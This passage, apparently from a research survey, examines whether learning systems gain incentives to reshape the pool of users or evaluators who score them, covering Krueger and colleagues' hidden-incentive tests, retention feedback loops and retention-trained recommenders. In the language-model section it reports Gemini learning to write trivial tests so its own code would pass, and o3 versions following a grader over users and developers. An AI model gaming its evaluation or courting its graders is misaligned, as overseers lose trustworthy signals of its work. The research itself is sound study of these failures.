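Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. (*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives an earlier version of this criterion.) In the news app's diagram, the pool lies on such a path, so the incentive is possible. If the developers score the app in a way that doesn't depend on who currently uses it, they remove the arrow from pool to score and therefore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a recommender that could get more clicks by altering users' opinions.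 They reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, which removes the path through users' changed opinions.

A path in the diagram does not prove that the incentive exists for a particular set of numbers. Under the median, for example, the pool affects the score in general, but losing the reader at −2 leaves the median at +1. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the method also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and the person drawing the diagram has to know what causes what.

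The answer also depends on which scores count as utility. Over two days, the app's diagram has these paths:

today's selection → today's score

today's selection → tomorrow's pool → tomorrow's score.

Tomorrow's pool lies on a path to the learner's utility if the learner maximises the total over both days, but not if it maximises only today's score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MONA* that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while one trained myopically has none beyond the current step. Krueger and colleagues would still say the incentive is present in the myopic case, because driving off the critic would improve the app's performance over time. They would expect it to be hidden from the learner, and they ran experiments to test this.

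### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" for learning algorithms, named after the small checks programmers run on individual parts of a program. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive if its training reveals it. In each test, a learner can accept a worse result now to make its future task easier. An algorithm passes if its learners don't do this.

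In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers each round. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. One number always has a variance of 1. The other has a variance of σ² in one hidden state and is exactly zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the number that always varies, the next round is in the state where the other number is zero.

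Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error. The easier state lowers the expected squared error on the following round by σ², so the worse prediction reduces the total expected error over the two rounds if σ² is greater than 0.25. A recommender does something similar if showing its users a poor selection today gives it a more predictable audience tomorrow.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the learner plays against its own previous move and earns the following rewards.

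| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last round, defecting raises its reward by 1/2 in this round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic learner should defect, while a learner that values the next round at more than half of the present one should cooperate. Despite its name, cooperation is the failure in this test. It corresponds to repelling the critic, since the learner gives up some reward now for better conditions later.

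Krueger and colleagues trained the learners in the first test by gradient descent on each round's error. In the second test, they used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it, with γ set to 0. These learners passed both tests, almost never showing the behaviour that improves later results.

### How selection among learners revealed the incentive

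The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate automatically. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then randomly changes all the learners' settings. The copies include the learned parameters, so copying spreads behaviour as well as settings.

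Each learner still learned only from immediate results, and the rewards stayed the same. The researchers ranked learners only by their results on the last step of each interval. Yet learners in large populations often failed both tests. In the second test, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, learners cooperated more when populations were larger and intervals were shorter.

One reason is that the ranking rewards learners for being in a good situation, including one they created earlier. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector tends to earn −1/2. The cooperator ranks higher and gets copied, even though it would have earned more on that step by defecting.

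Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five learners, an interval of one step and no learning except by copying. All five start by cooperating and earn 0. One then switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step the second learner earns 1/2, because the last move in its environment was still a cooperation, while the original defector earns −1/2. If neither changes again, both earn −1/2 on the step after that. The three remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm begins to replace defectors with cooperators. Defection gets a brief advantage each time it appears but does not take over.

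Suppose a company ran twenty versions of the news app in twenty towns and each month replaced the worst four with copies of the best four. A version that repelled its critics in the first week would have a high average by the end of the month, so the company would copy it. This could happen even if no version had learned that losing critics raises its average. Companies also select among versions of their products by comparing them on live users, as Meta did with its chat models. But they usually compare far fewer versions, far less often, and the experiments found this effect mainly with large populations and frequent copying.

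### Longer horizons and misleading correlations

Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training reveals the incentive in at least two ways, and they tested each with an algorithm that lacked the other.

One explanation is that selection takes place over a longer period than the learner's own training. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the copying step with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Some learners then cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1. This fits the explanation, since the total includes no later reward when T is 1.

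But population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, probably because what a learner does now is correlated with what it did before. The researchers isolated this correlation with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set γ to 0, used no population, and had the learner choose at random 10% of the time.

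If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would correctly defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its last action mainly gets two of the payoffs in the table, −1/2 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is as good as defecting. When a cooperating learner tries defecting, it first earns 1/2, which can raise its estimate for defecting enough for it to switch. Repeated defection then earns −1/2 each time, so the estimate falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

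In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learners cooperated most of the time, with both estimates staying near −0.07. This behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the learner always ended up defecting unless they gave it a false memory of defecting twice and started the environment as though it had just cooperated. The result shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning often fails in this way.

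### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next tried population-based training in a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty and a level of interest in each type of article. Loyalty determines how often users of that type turn up. Every step runs as follows.

1. The simulation draws one user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
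2. The recommender, a small neural network that knows the user's type, chooses an article type for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
4. The loyalty of that user type rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. That type's interest in the top article grows a little, since exposure to a story tends to make people more receptive to it.

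Exactly one user arrives at each step, so the recommender can change which types of user arrive but not how many users do. It is scored on average accuracy, which rises if the hard-to-predict types stop coming.

The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel and repeated the experiment 20 times, with and without population-based training. When they used population-based training, selection took place every ten steps. They measured the change in the user base by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. They measured the change in interests by the angle between each user type's original and current interests.

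The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the user base and users' interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall.

More accurate recommenders might cause more change simply because showing people what they like makes them more loyal. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared equally accurate recommenders. Population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more change above it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

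This is suggestive, but a recommender becomes more accurate when it loses its least predictable users, so matching on accuracy doesn't fully separate better prediction from having users who are easier to predict.

The simulation also can't show that real recommenders narrow their audiences. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift is built into the simulation. They wrote the rule that makes a type more common when it likes the top article, so a type that gets ahead tends to get further ahead, whatever the recommender's incentives. Only the difference that population-based training made is evidence about incentives. That difference was consistent across settings as long as the user types started about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests (0.03 against 0.003), and neither came from data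 on real readers.

### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. With 20 learners and 20 copies, the first learner acts in copy 1, then copy 2, and so on, returning to copy 1 only after visiting all the others. If it makes a sacrifice to improve conditions in one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. Under population-based training, the sacrifice hurts the learner that made it, because the algorithm ranks that learner against the one that benefited.

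Context swapping brought the behaviour in both unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also stopped any Q-learner from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method failed in the news recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. The copies start with the same users but drift apart, so after a while a recommendation that works in one copy may not work in the next.

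Real products would have the same difficulty. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, so a news app would need many groups of readers that didn't share stories with each other.

### Do language models pursue delayed gains?

A direct test for language models would let a model's answers change who rates it later in training, and check whether the model learns to exploit this. If the ratings that ChatGPT's developers train on reflect only the response itself, training gives a response no credit for attracting friendlier users next month, so the incentive should be hidden. Three recent studies are relevant to whether it would stay hidden under other kinds of training.

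Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a model would weaken its own evaluation for a later reward. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The model first wrote test cases and earned reward if they were correct, even if they covered the problem poorly. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

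The researchers also trained the model myopically, so that the reward for the program didn't affect how it learned to write tests. Instead, an overseer judged how useful the tests would be. This model earned less reward but wrote much better programs. But as with population-based training, factors outside the learner could undermine myopic learning. When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, the model could again learn to exploit the evaluation over several steps.

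A language model can learn to make its evaluator more lenient when the benefit comes one step later in the same training episode. Learning to change a pool of users would be harder, because the benefit might come weeks later, through thousands of other conversations.

But a capable model might not need to discover the benefit by trial and error if it already has beliefs about how developers grade it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such beliefs affect behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, that preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy uses its grader's preferred style more often than the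 other copy does, the model is following the grader over the other authority.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, while their responses to the other authorities changed much less. In another test, a late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These results make it more plausible that a model could act on an incentive it had only read about. But the model was pursuing approval for its current output, and the study did not test whether it would accept a lower reward now to get a higher one in a later episode.

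*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studied a delay of weeks in a setting where the designers want the model to keep customers. Language models ran the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days, with the aim of increasing the value of the business. In some versions, restaurants and caterers that received incomplete deliveries quietly ordered less in later weeks. The model could protect their orders by having missing goods bought locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price. These customers did not rate the model, but the problem has the same structure as retaining evaluators, because the model accepts a loss now to keep a larger pool of business later.

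Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. A closer analysis covered nine models and 323 runs in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 21.4% of these runs, the model wrote that its own incomplete deliveries were reducing orders, but in only 3.7% of runs did it also extend protection to every customer within three days. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

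Some of the other models may have had less need to react. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all its customers' orders and GPT-6 Astra 93.5% of them. Bansal and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's protection rose more after day 14 when customers reacted to shortfalls than when they didn't. None of the nine showed a clearly larger rise. In most runs, the models did not respond promptly to the incentive, even when they had described the problem correctly.

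Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning. They started it partway through recorded runs, let it continue to day 90, and rewarded it if it finished with more profit than the original run. In a business it had not seen in training, the trained model switched off customer protection 1.0 times per run, compared with 5.8 for the untrained one. The share of runs losing more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. Both models were instructed to protect all customers from the first day, so the training made the model follow its instructions more consistently. The result does not show that the model worked out for itself that keeping customers is profitable.

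## Can the pool change when no system gains from changing it?

A pool can lose most of a minority even if no system has learned that it would gain from the loss. This can happen whenever people leave a system that serves them badly and developers retrain it on whoever remains. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Discouraged speakers stop using it and no longer supply training data, so the retrained version may serve the remaining minority-accent speakers even worse.

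Average error may well fall when badly served users leave, so an incentive can exist in Krueger and colleagues' terms. But each version is the best fit to its current users, and training doesn't reward it for who uses the system next.

### Retraining on whoever remains

In the model that Hashimoto and colleagues study, users belong to groups, and the developers don't know who belongs to which. Each round has three steps.

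1. The developers choose the model θ with the lowest average loss over current users. A user's loss measures how badly the model serves them.
2. A fraction ν(R) of each group stays, where R is the group's average loss. The retention function ν falls as R rises.
3. A fixed number of new users, b, joins each group.

A group with λ users therefore has λ × ν(R) + b users in the next round.

Suppose the news app must choose one position θ for its front page on a scale from −1 (all local news) to +1 (all football). Half its readers want −1 and half want +1, and a reader who wants z has a loss of (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of what readers want, here 0, which gives every reader a loss of 1. If the share of readers who stay each month is exp(−loss), about 37% stay. With 1,000 newcomers to each group every month, both groups hold steady at about 1,582 readers.

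Hashimoto and colleagues analyse this two-group case without the app example and find that the even split is unstable. If chance leaves the app with 1,632 football readers and 1,532 local readers, the mean moves to 0.03, which lowers the football readers' loss to 0.94 and raises the local readers' loss to 1.06. As a result, 39.1% of the football readers stay, but only 34.5% of the local readers do. A month later the app has 1,639 football readers and 1,529 local readers, so the gap has grown from 100 to 110. It keeps growing by about 10% a month while it is small.

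The app ends up running almost nothing but football. Football readers hardly ever leave, while local readers have a loss close to 4, and fewer than 2% of them stay for a second month. New local readers keep arriving, so the group never disappears, but its share of the pool shrinks towards zero.

For k groups of equal size with equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

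M > k(1 − ν) / |ν′|,

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function at the shared loss. M measures how far retraining shifts loss from one group to another when their shares change. In the news app, moving the front page by a small amount changes one group's loss at a rate of −2 and the other's at +2, and the average loss has a curvature of 2, so M = (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, any small imbalance grows.

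The margin is narrow, and different assumptions can change the result. If retention were exp(−2 × loss), the right-hand side would be about 6.4 and the gap would shrink. Only 14% of readers would stay each month, so newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would restore the balance. But if loss were the plain distance between θ and z, the best position would be the median, which jumps to whichever group is larger, so no retention function could make the even split stable.

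Newcomers restore the balance between groups only if they don't resemble the existing pool. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates a platform where they do resemble it and nobody retrains the system. The platform starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another, and recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Users who get no recommendation leave, and the platform replaces each with a newcomer whose chance of belonging to a group equals that group's share of the pool at the start of the round. The first group loses about 25 members in the first round on average, and eventually shrinks to a small fraction of the pool.

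The drift also depends on a conflict between the groups. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a recommender that must work out whether each listener prefers popular or niche music. They prove that both groups stay if the recommender can separate them well enough, and that otherwise the niche group leaves once the popular group's share passes a threshold. In their baseline simulation the threshold was 35%, so niche listeners disappeared even when they made up half the population. In another run, both groups grew at first before the niche group began to shrink.

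Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. They counted a listener as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. The logs don't show why they left. The long decline of the niche group comes from a simulation that the researchers fitted to the data.

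### Giving more weight to the people served worst

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over current users. DRO minimises the highest average loss that can result from reweighting those users within a set distance of the actual mix. If the model serves one group badly, some reweighting gives that group more influence, so its losses can't be ignored in training. The developers don't have to know who is in the group, only a lower bound α on its share of the pool. They then allow reweightings up to a distance of (1/α − 1)², which is 16 when α is one fifth.

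Training can do this by minimising the average of max(loss − η, 0)², where η is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. Improving service lowers this average most for people whose losses are far above the cutoff, and not at all for people whose losses are already below it.

In a simulated classification task, two groups began at equal size and with similar accuracy. With ordinary training, accuracy for one group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds, whereas distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept it at about 80%.

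Hashimoto and colleagues then tested DRO on an autocomplete system, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained models on five mixes, in which 10% to 90% of the tweets were in African-American English, once with ordinary training and once with DRO. Each of 1,000 online workers used one model to retype ten tweets from one of the two groups, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mix, then used their model of the pool to simulate how it would change over time.

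With DRO, the minority group's median satisfaction was 4.0, against 3.7 with ordinary training, and its retention was 0.85 instead of 0.7. Both fell slightly for the majority. The workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words. These results are better evidence than an invented retention function, but the study did not observe a pool changing, since nobody in it left a service. The researchers also decided which dialect each worker typed, so many workers may have been imitating someone else's speech.

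DRO can also fail to settle when people respond quickly. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example that fits the news app. Suppose 40% of readers are football readers, who want +1, and 60% are local readers, who want −1. DRO gives extra weight to the smaller group and chooses a position of 0.2, which attracts football readers until they make up 60%. It now serves local readers worse, so it moves to −0.2, and the shares swap back. This cycle repeats for ever. Jin and colleagues propose gentler penalties on high losses and prove that the system then settles if the pool doesn't respond too strongly.

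Hashimoto and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, which is that an adversary can create a group of users with high losses that can easily look like a neglected minority. If someone registers a few hundred accounts on the news app and has them rate every sensible front page badly, ordinary averaging gives those accounts influence in proportion to their number, whereas DRO gives them more.

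Innocent errors have the same effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that DRO was unstable and did worse than ordinary training on a dataset of 5,049 people used to predict reoffending. DRO became stable when they removed the 1,000 examples that ordinary models fitted worst, and unstable again when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. They propose discarding the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step and applying DRO to the rest. They present this as an answer to the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open, and it improved results. But developers have to guess how much of the data is bad. If a real minority is smaller than the discarded fraction and the model serves it very badly, the method may discard the people it was supposed to protect.

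### Fairness rules that make the imbalance worse

Developers who do know the groups might instead require equal treatment. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this with a system that accepts or rejects people according to whether a score passes a threshold. Group sizes follow the same rule as before, with a share of each group staying and a fixed number arriving. If the retention rates settle at π₁ and π₂, the long-run ratio of the first group to the second is

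(b₁ / b₂) × (1 − π₂) / (1 − π₁).

Small differences in retention can therefore lead to large differences in group size. If two groups gain new people at the same rate, but one retains 90% of its members each period and the other retains 80%, the first ends up twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues compared four rules: the same threshold for both groups, the same acceptance rate, the same rate of wrongly accepting people, and the same average loss. When people leave because of errors, the first three rules can cause a group that begins to shrink to keep shrinking. In simulations, one group came to dominate even when more people from the other group were arriving. Only the same average loss kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals.

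Without a fairness rule, each group in this model could have its own best threshold, whatever its size. A rule such as equal acceptance rates ties the two thresholds together, so the system has to compromise, and the compromise with the lowest average loss favours the larger group.

Equal loss works because loss is what makes people leave. If people left for another reason, such as seeing unqualified applicants accepted, equal loss would no longer have that advantage. In this model, equal loss also requires the system to serve the easier group less well than it could, because each group could already have its best threshold.

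### When people can choose between systems

People who leave one service often join another. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study several services that each adjust to their current users, while users spend more time on whichever service has a lower loss for them, in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. They prove that the total loss across all users never rises, and that in a stable outcome each group uses only one service, except in a fragile case where several services are all ideal for the same group. They suggest that language models could specialise in this way if one is better at creative writing, another is better at homework questions, and each attracts more of the prompts it already handles well.

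Competition can therefore help a minority that a single service would have neglected, but it doesn't always. Suppose 45% of readers want a position of 0, 45% want 1 and 10% want 5, and there are two news apps. The best arrangement puts one app at 0.5 and the other at 5, for an average loss of 0.225. Another arrangement is also stable by Dean and colleagues' conditions. In it, one app is at 0 and the other is at about 1.73, serving both the readers who want 1 and those who want 5. No group would do better by switching apps, yet the average loss is 1.31, nearly six times as high, and the smallest group's loss is 10.7.

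Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split services in two, letting users and services settle after each split. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off than before.

Specialisation can also hurt the services. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that each service aims to perform well for the whole population, and that users sometimes choose the service with the lowest loss and sometimes stick with their usual one. A service that fits its present users becomes less attractive to everyone else, so it never gets the data it would need to improve. Narang and colleagues prove that when users follow habit at least half the time, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole even though a good model exists. They call this the overspecialization trap. The narrowing of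 the pool works against the service's own goal, so it can't be a strategy for reaching that goal.

One proposed way out is to let a service query its rivals' models. The service collects their predictions for a sample of cases from the whole population and trains on these along with its own users' data. In a test on census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, five services predicted who was employed. When one service learned from its rivals' predictions, its accuracy over the whole population rose from about 60% to about 78%. That was within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone. Just 50 queries produced most of the gain.

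The records were real, but Narang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to assign each person's favourite service. The method also requires some knowledge of the market, such as which rival is best or which rival each kind of user prefers. If a system learns from people's feedback, a rival's model can also stand in for missing evaluators only to the extent that it has learned their preferences, and people who get poor results from every service remain unrepresented.

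### Telling drift from exploitation

A pool that drifted on its own may look just like one that a system has learned to change. Total headcounts and average scores don't show which happened, but experiments could.

Comparing a system that developers keep retraining with a copy they leave alone would separate the effect of retraining on a pool of evaluators from ordinary turnover. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a simulation of recommendations for places to visit, where retraining accounted for 55–75% of the venues that people stopped visiting. With evaluators, the comparison would not show whether the retrained system was exploiting anything, because drift and exploitation can both work through retraining.

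One can tell drift from exploitation by checking whether the system accepts a worse result on today's users for the sake of tomorrow's. An exploiting system might do this, but a drifting system never should, because drift comes from repeatedly fitting the current pool. Jin and colleagues make a related distinction between a "performative stable" model, which best fits the data that arise when it is in use, and a "performative optimal" one, which has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is taken into account. For example, with an even split of readers, the news app could set its front page at 0.5 instead of 0. Average loss would rise from 1 to 1.25 that month, then fall to about 0.9 the next month as local readers left, and keep falling.

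An exploiter may be hard to identify because it may need only a tiny increase in loss. Moving the front page to 0.1 raises the average loss by just 1%, and the instability then causes the rest of the change in the pool. Measurement error could easily hide an increase that small, and an imperfectly trained model might make the same move by accident.

Developers can run a stronger test by removing every way in which later results can affect training or selection. If the pool still shifts as fast, the shift is probably drift. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender showed both drift and an effect of selection, because its user base narrowed even without selection among recommenders, but more slowly than with it.

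It matters whether a system gains from people leaving, because a remedy for one case may not work in the other. Making a learner myopic can remove its reward for driving people away, but every model in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations was already myopic, and the minority left anyway. To stop drift, developers have to serve small groups better or find out what the people who left would have wanted.

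Giving more weight to the worst-served people protects them from neglect, but it can also strengthen a system's incentive to drive them out if the system can influence who stays. In the earlier example, the app's five readers have scores of +2, +1, +1, 0 and −2. If the reader at −2 leaves, the ordinary average rises by 0.6. If developers instead score the app on the average of its two lowest scores, her departure raises the result from −1 to 0.5, a gain of 1.5.

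## What happens when recommender systems are trained to keep users?

Some developers train recommender systems directly on whether people come back. The number of people giving feedback then becomes part of what the system maximises, and the system is rewarded for keeping someone whether or not that person likes it any better.

### Turning a return visit into a reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses a system of this kind called RLUR, which Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. It builds on models that make eight predictions about each video, such as how long the user will watch and whether they will comment. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the user the six videos with the highest totals. RLUR chooses the weights separately for each request, so it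 might favour long views for one user and comments for another.

The reward depends on the time between sessions. If T₁ is the gap between a user's first session and their second, T₂ the next gap, and so on, RLUR tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ set to 0.95. In a simulator that the researchers built from Kuaishou's logs, a basic version with γ at 0.9 brought users back after 1.96 days on average, compared with 2.00 days when γ was 0. Even with γ at 0 this learner isn't myopic, because the next return is itself a later effect.

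The formula works only if everyone eventually returns. Someone who comes back every two days forever adds 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 to the total. If the log recorded a permanent departure as one ten-day gap with nothing after it, that person would add only 10, so losing them would improve the system's score. Imitation learners had the same problem when every step earned a negative reward. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by modelling an endless series of sessions, and in their simulator everyone returns within ten days. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) proposes maximising the reciprocal of the gap instead, which avoids the problem because someone who never returns contributes zero, the lowest possible score.

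Return visits are hard to learn from. A user may watch dozens of videos in a session, and the time until their next visit doesn't show which videos affected it. That time also depends on weekends, public events and how often the person usually opens the app. RLUR therefore divides the actual time by the predicted time and caps the result at 3. It also learns separate policies for more and less active users, so that the active ones don't dominate training.

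Another problem is that a reward may arrive hours or days after the recommendations that led to it, when the system has changed and might no longer make them. Cai and colleagues therefore give less weight to training examples that differ most from the system's current behaviour. They also add immediate rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, so RLUR isn't trained on retention alone.

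### How much retention rose in live trials

Cai and colleagues randomly split Kuaishou's users between RLUR and a standard method that searches for good weights by trial and error. The gap grew for about 100 days. By then, RLUR users opened the app 0.450% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. One-day retention was up 0.053% and seven-day retention was up 0.063%. The researchers say that a 0.01% rise in retention is statistically significant on platforms like theirs, but they give no margins of error for these results.

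In *AURO*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a successor on a large short-video app. They found that a user's chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in another, and that other behaviour fluctuated too. AURO adds a component that tracks how well the current policy is likely to do, so the system can adapt when users' behaviour changes. It also uses its own estimates to compare several sets of weights before showing users the results of one.

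The trial lasted two weeks, with an average of 25 million active users a day across randomly assigned groups. Compared with RLUR, AURO raised the average return rate over seven days by 0.0138% (±0.0089%), or about one extra returning user for every 7,000 who would have returned anyway. Another algorithm, ESCP, raised it by 0.0123%, so the result doesn't show that AURO was better than ESCP at keeping users. AURO had a clearer lead on comments, which rose by 0.84% with AURO and fell by 0.20% with ESCP.

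Retention can also rise when it isn't the reward. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, trained a system to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. Its rewards are based on how a viewer responds to a particular creator, such as by watching their videos, following them or sending them a paid gift. In November and December 2024, the researchers tested the system on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

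The paper describes a 0.02% gain as reflecting millions of additional active users, but this can't be right. Even if a billion people used the app each week, 0.021% of them would be 210,000.

These trials all compare one working recommender with another, so they measure what the new method added. They don't show how many people the app would have kept with a recommender that ignored engagement.

### When dissatisfied users leave for good

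A system that maximises only clicks still has an incentive to keep users, because users who leave stop clicking. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that choice. A user of unknown type arrives, and the system recommends a category in each round. Each click earns the system a reward of 1 and keeps the user for another round. A user who doesn't click may leave for good.

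Their worked example has two types of reader and two categories of article, here called economics and sport. Suppose readers leave as soon as they see an article they don't click.

| | Economics readers (40% of arrivals) | Sport readers (60% of arrivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking economics | 50% | 28% |
| Chance of clicking sport | 40% | 39% |

A new reader has a 39.4% chance of clicking on sport and a 36.8% chance of clicking on economics. But the best policy is to show sport until the seventh recommendation and economics from then on.

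Six clicks on sport raise the chance that this is an economics reader from 40% to about 44%. Sport is still more likely than economics to get the next click (39.4% against 37.6%). An economics reader will make 1 further click on average if she sees only economics, and 0.67 if she sees only sport. A sport reader will make 0.39 if she sees only economics, and 0.64 if she sees only sport. Weighted by the chance of each type of reader, the expected number of further clicks is now slightly higher for economics (0.656) than for sport (0.651).

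At that point, the policy that gets the most clicks over a reader's whole stay has a higher risk of losing the reader immediately. Because the system can't distinguish the two types of reader, it drives off more sport readers to keep economics readers for longer. If all readers were of one type, the best policy would always recommend the same category.

In this example, only about four readers in a thousand ever see a seventh article, and switching gains only about 0.00001 clicks per reader over always showing sport. The example proves that a system can get more clicks by trading one kind of reader for another, but not that the gain is often large.

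### When satisfied users attract others like them

In departing bandits, the mix of new arrivals stays the same whatever the system does. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, instead assume that satisfied users attract others with similar tastes. They give the example of a news site that publishes liberal articles and so attracts more liberal readers. In their model, one user arrives at a time and stays for one recommendation. The chance that the next user likes option a is

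(Sₐ + θₐ)^α / Σ (S + θ)^α,

where Sₐ is the total reward that option has earned so far, θₐ is its initial popularity, and the sum in the denominator covers all the options. The larger α is, the more strongly past success attracts new fans.

Suppose football and local news start out equally popular on the news app, with θ = 1 for each. After nine clicks on football and none on local news, the probability that the next reader likes football is 10/11 (91%) if α is 1 and 100/101 (99%) if α is 2.

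Over a long period, the system does best by always showing the option whose fans click most often. If football fans click on football 80% of the time and local readers click on local news 60% of the time, the best policy is to show only football. The app's audience then shifts almost entirely to football fans, and its click rate approaches 80%. The app never has to drive local readers away, because they stop arriving. A service can lose a minority through repeated retraining even if nothing rewards the loss, but here the policy is best because it changes the audience.

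Early choices matter because they affect who arrives later. A standard bandit algorithm, UCB, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. If the first few readers to see football happen not to like it, the estimate falls and no new football fans arrive to correct it. Shah and colleagues prove that UCB may never get a click on the best option. An algorithm that experiments at random and then commits to the apparent winner isn't reliable either, because one option may build up an audience by luck during the experiment.

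Their solution, Balanced Exploration, repeatedly shows the option that has earned the least so far. This keeps the audience mixed until the system has enough evidence to commit to one option. The method protects the platform from building the wrong audience, but it doesn't help local readers, who lose out once the system settles on football.

Other work models control of the audience more explicitly. In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021), the platform pays users to choose its preferred option until that option dominates. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) derives the policy that maximises the expected share of one type of user in the population. Under that policy, the share approaches the same long-run value whatever its starting value.

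### Treating departure as fixed

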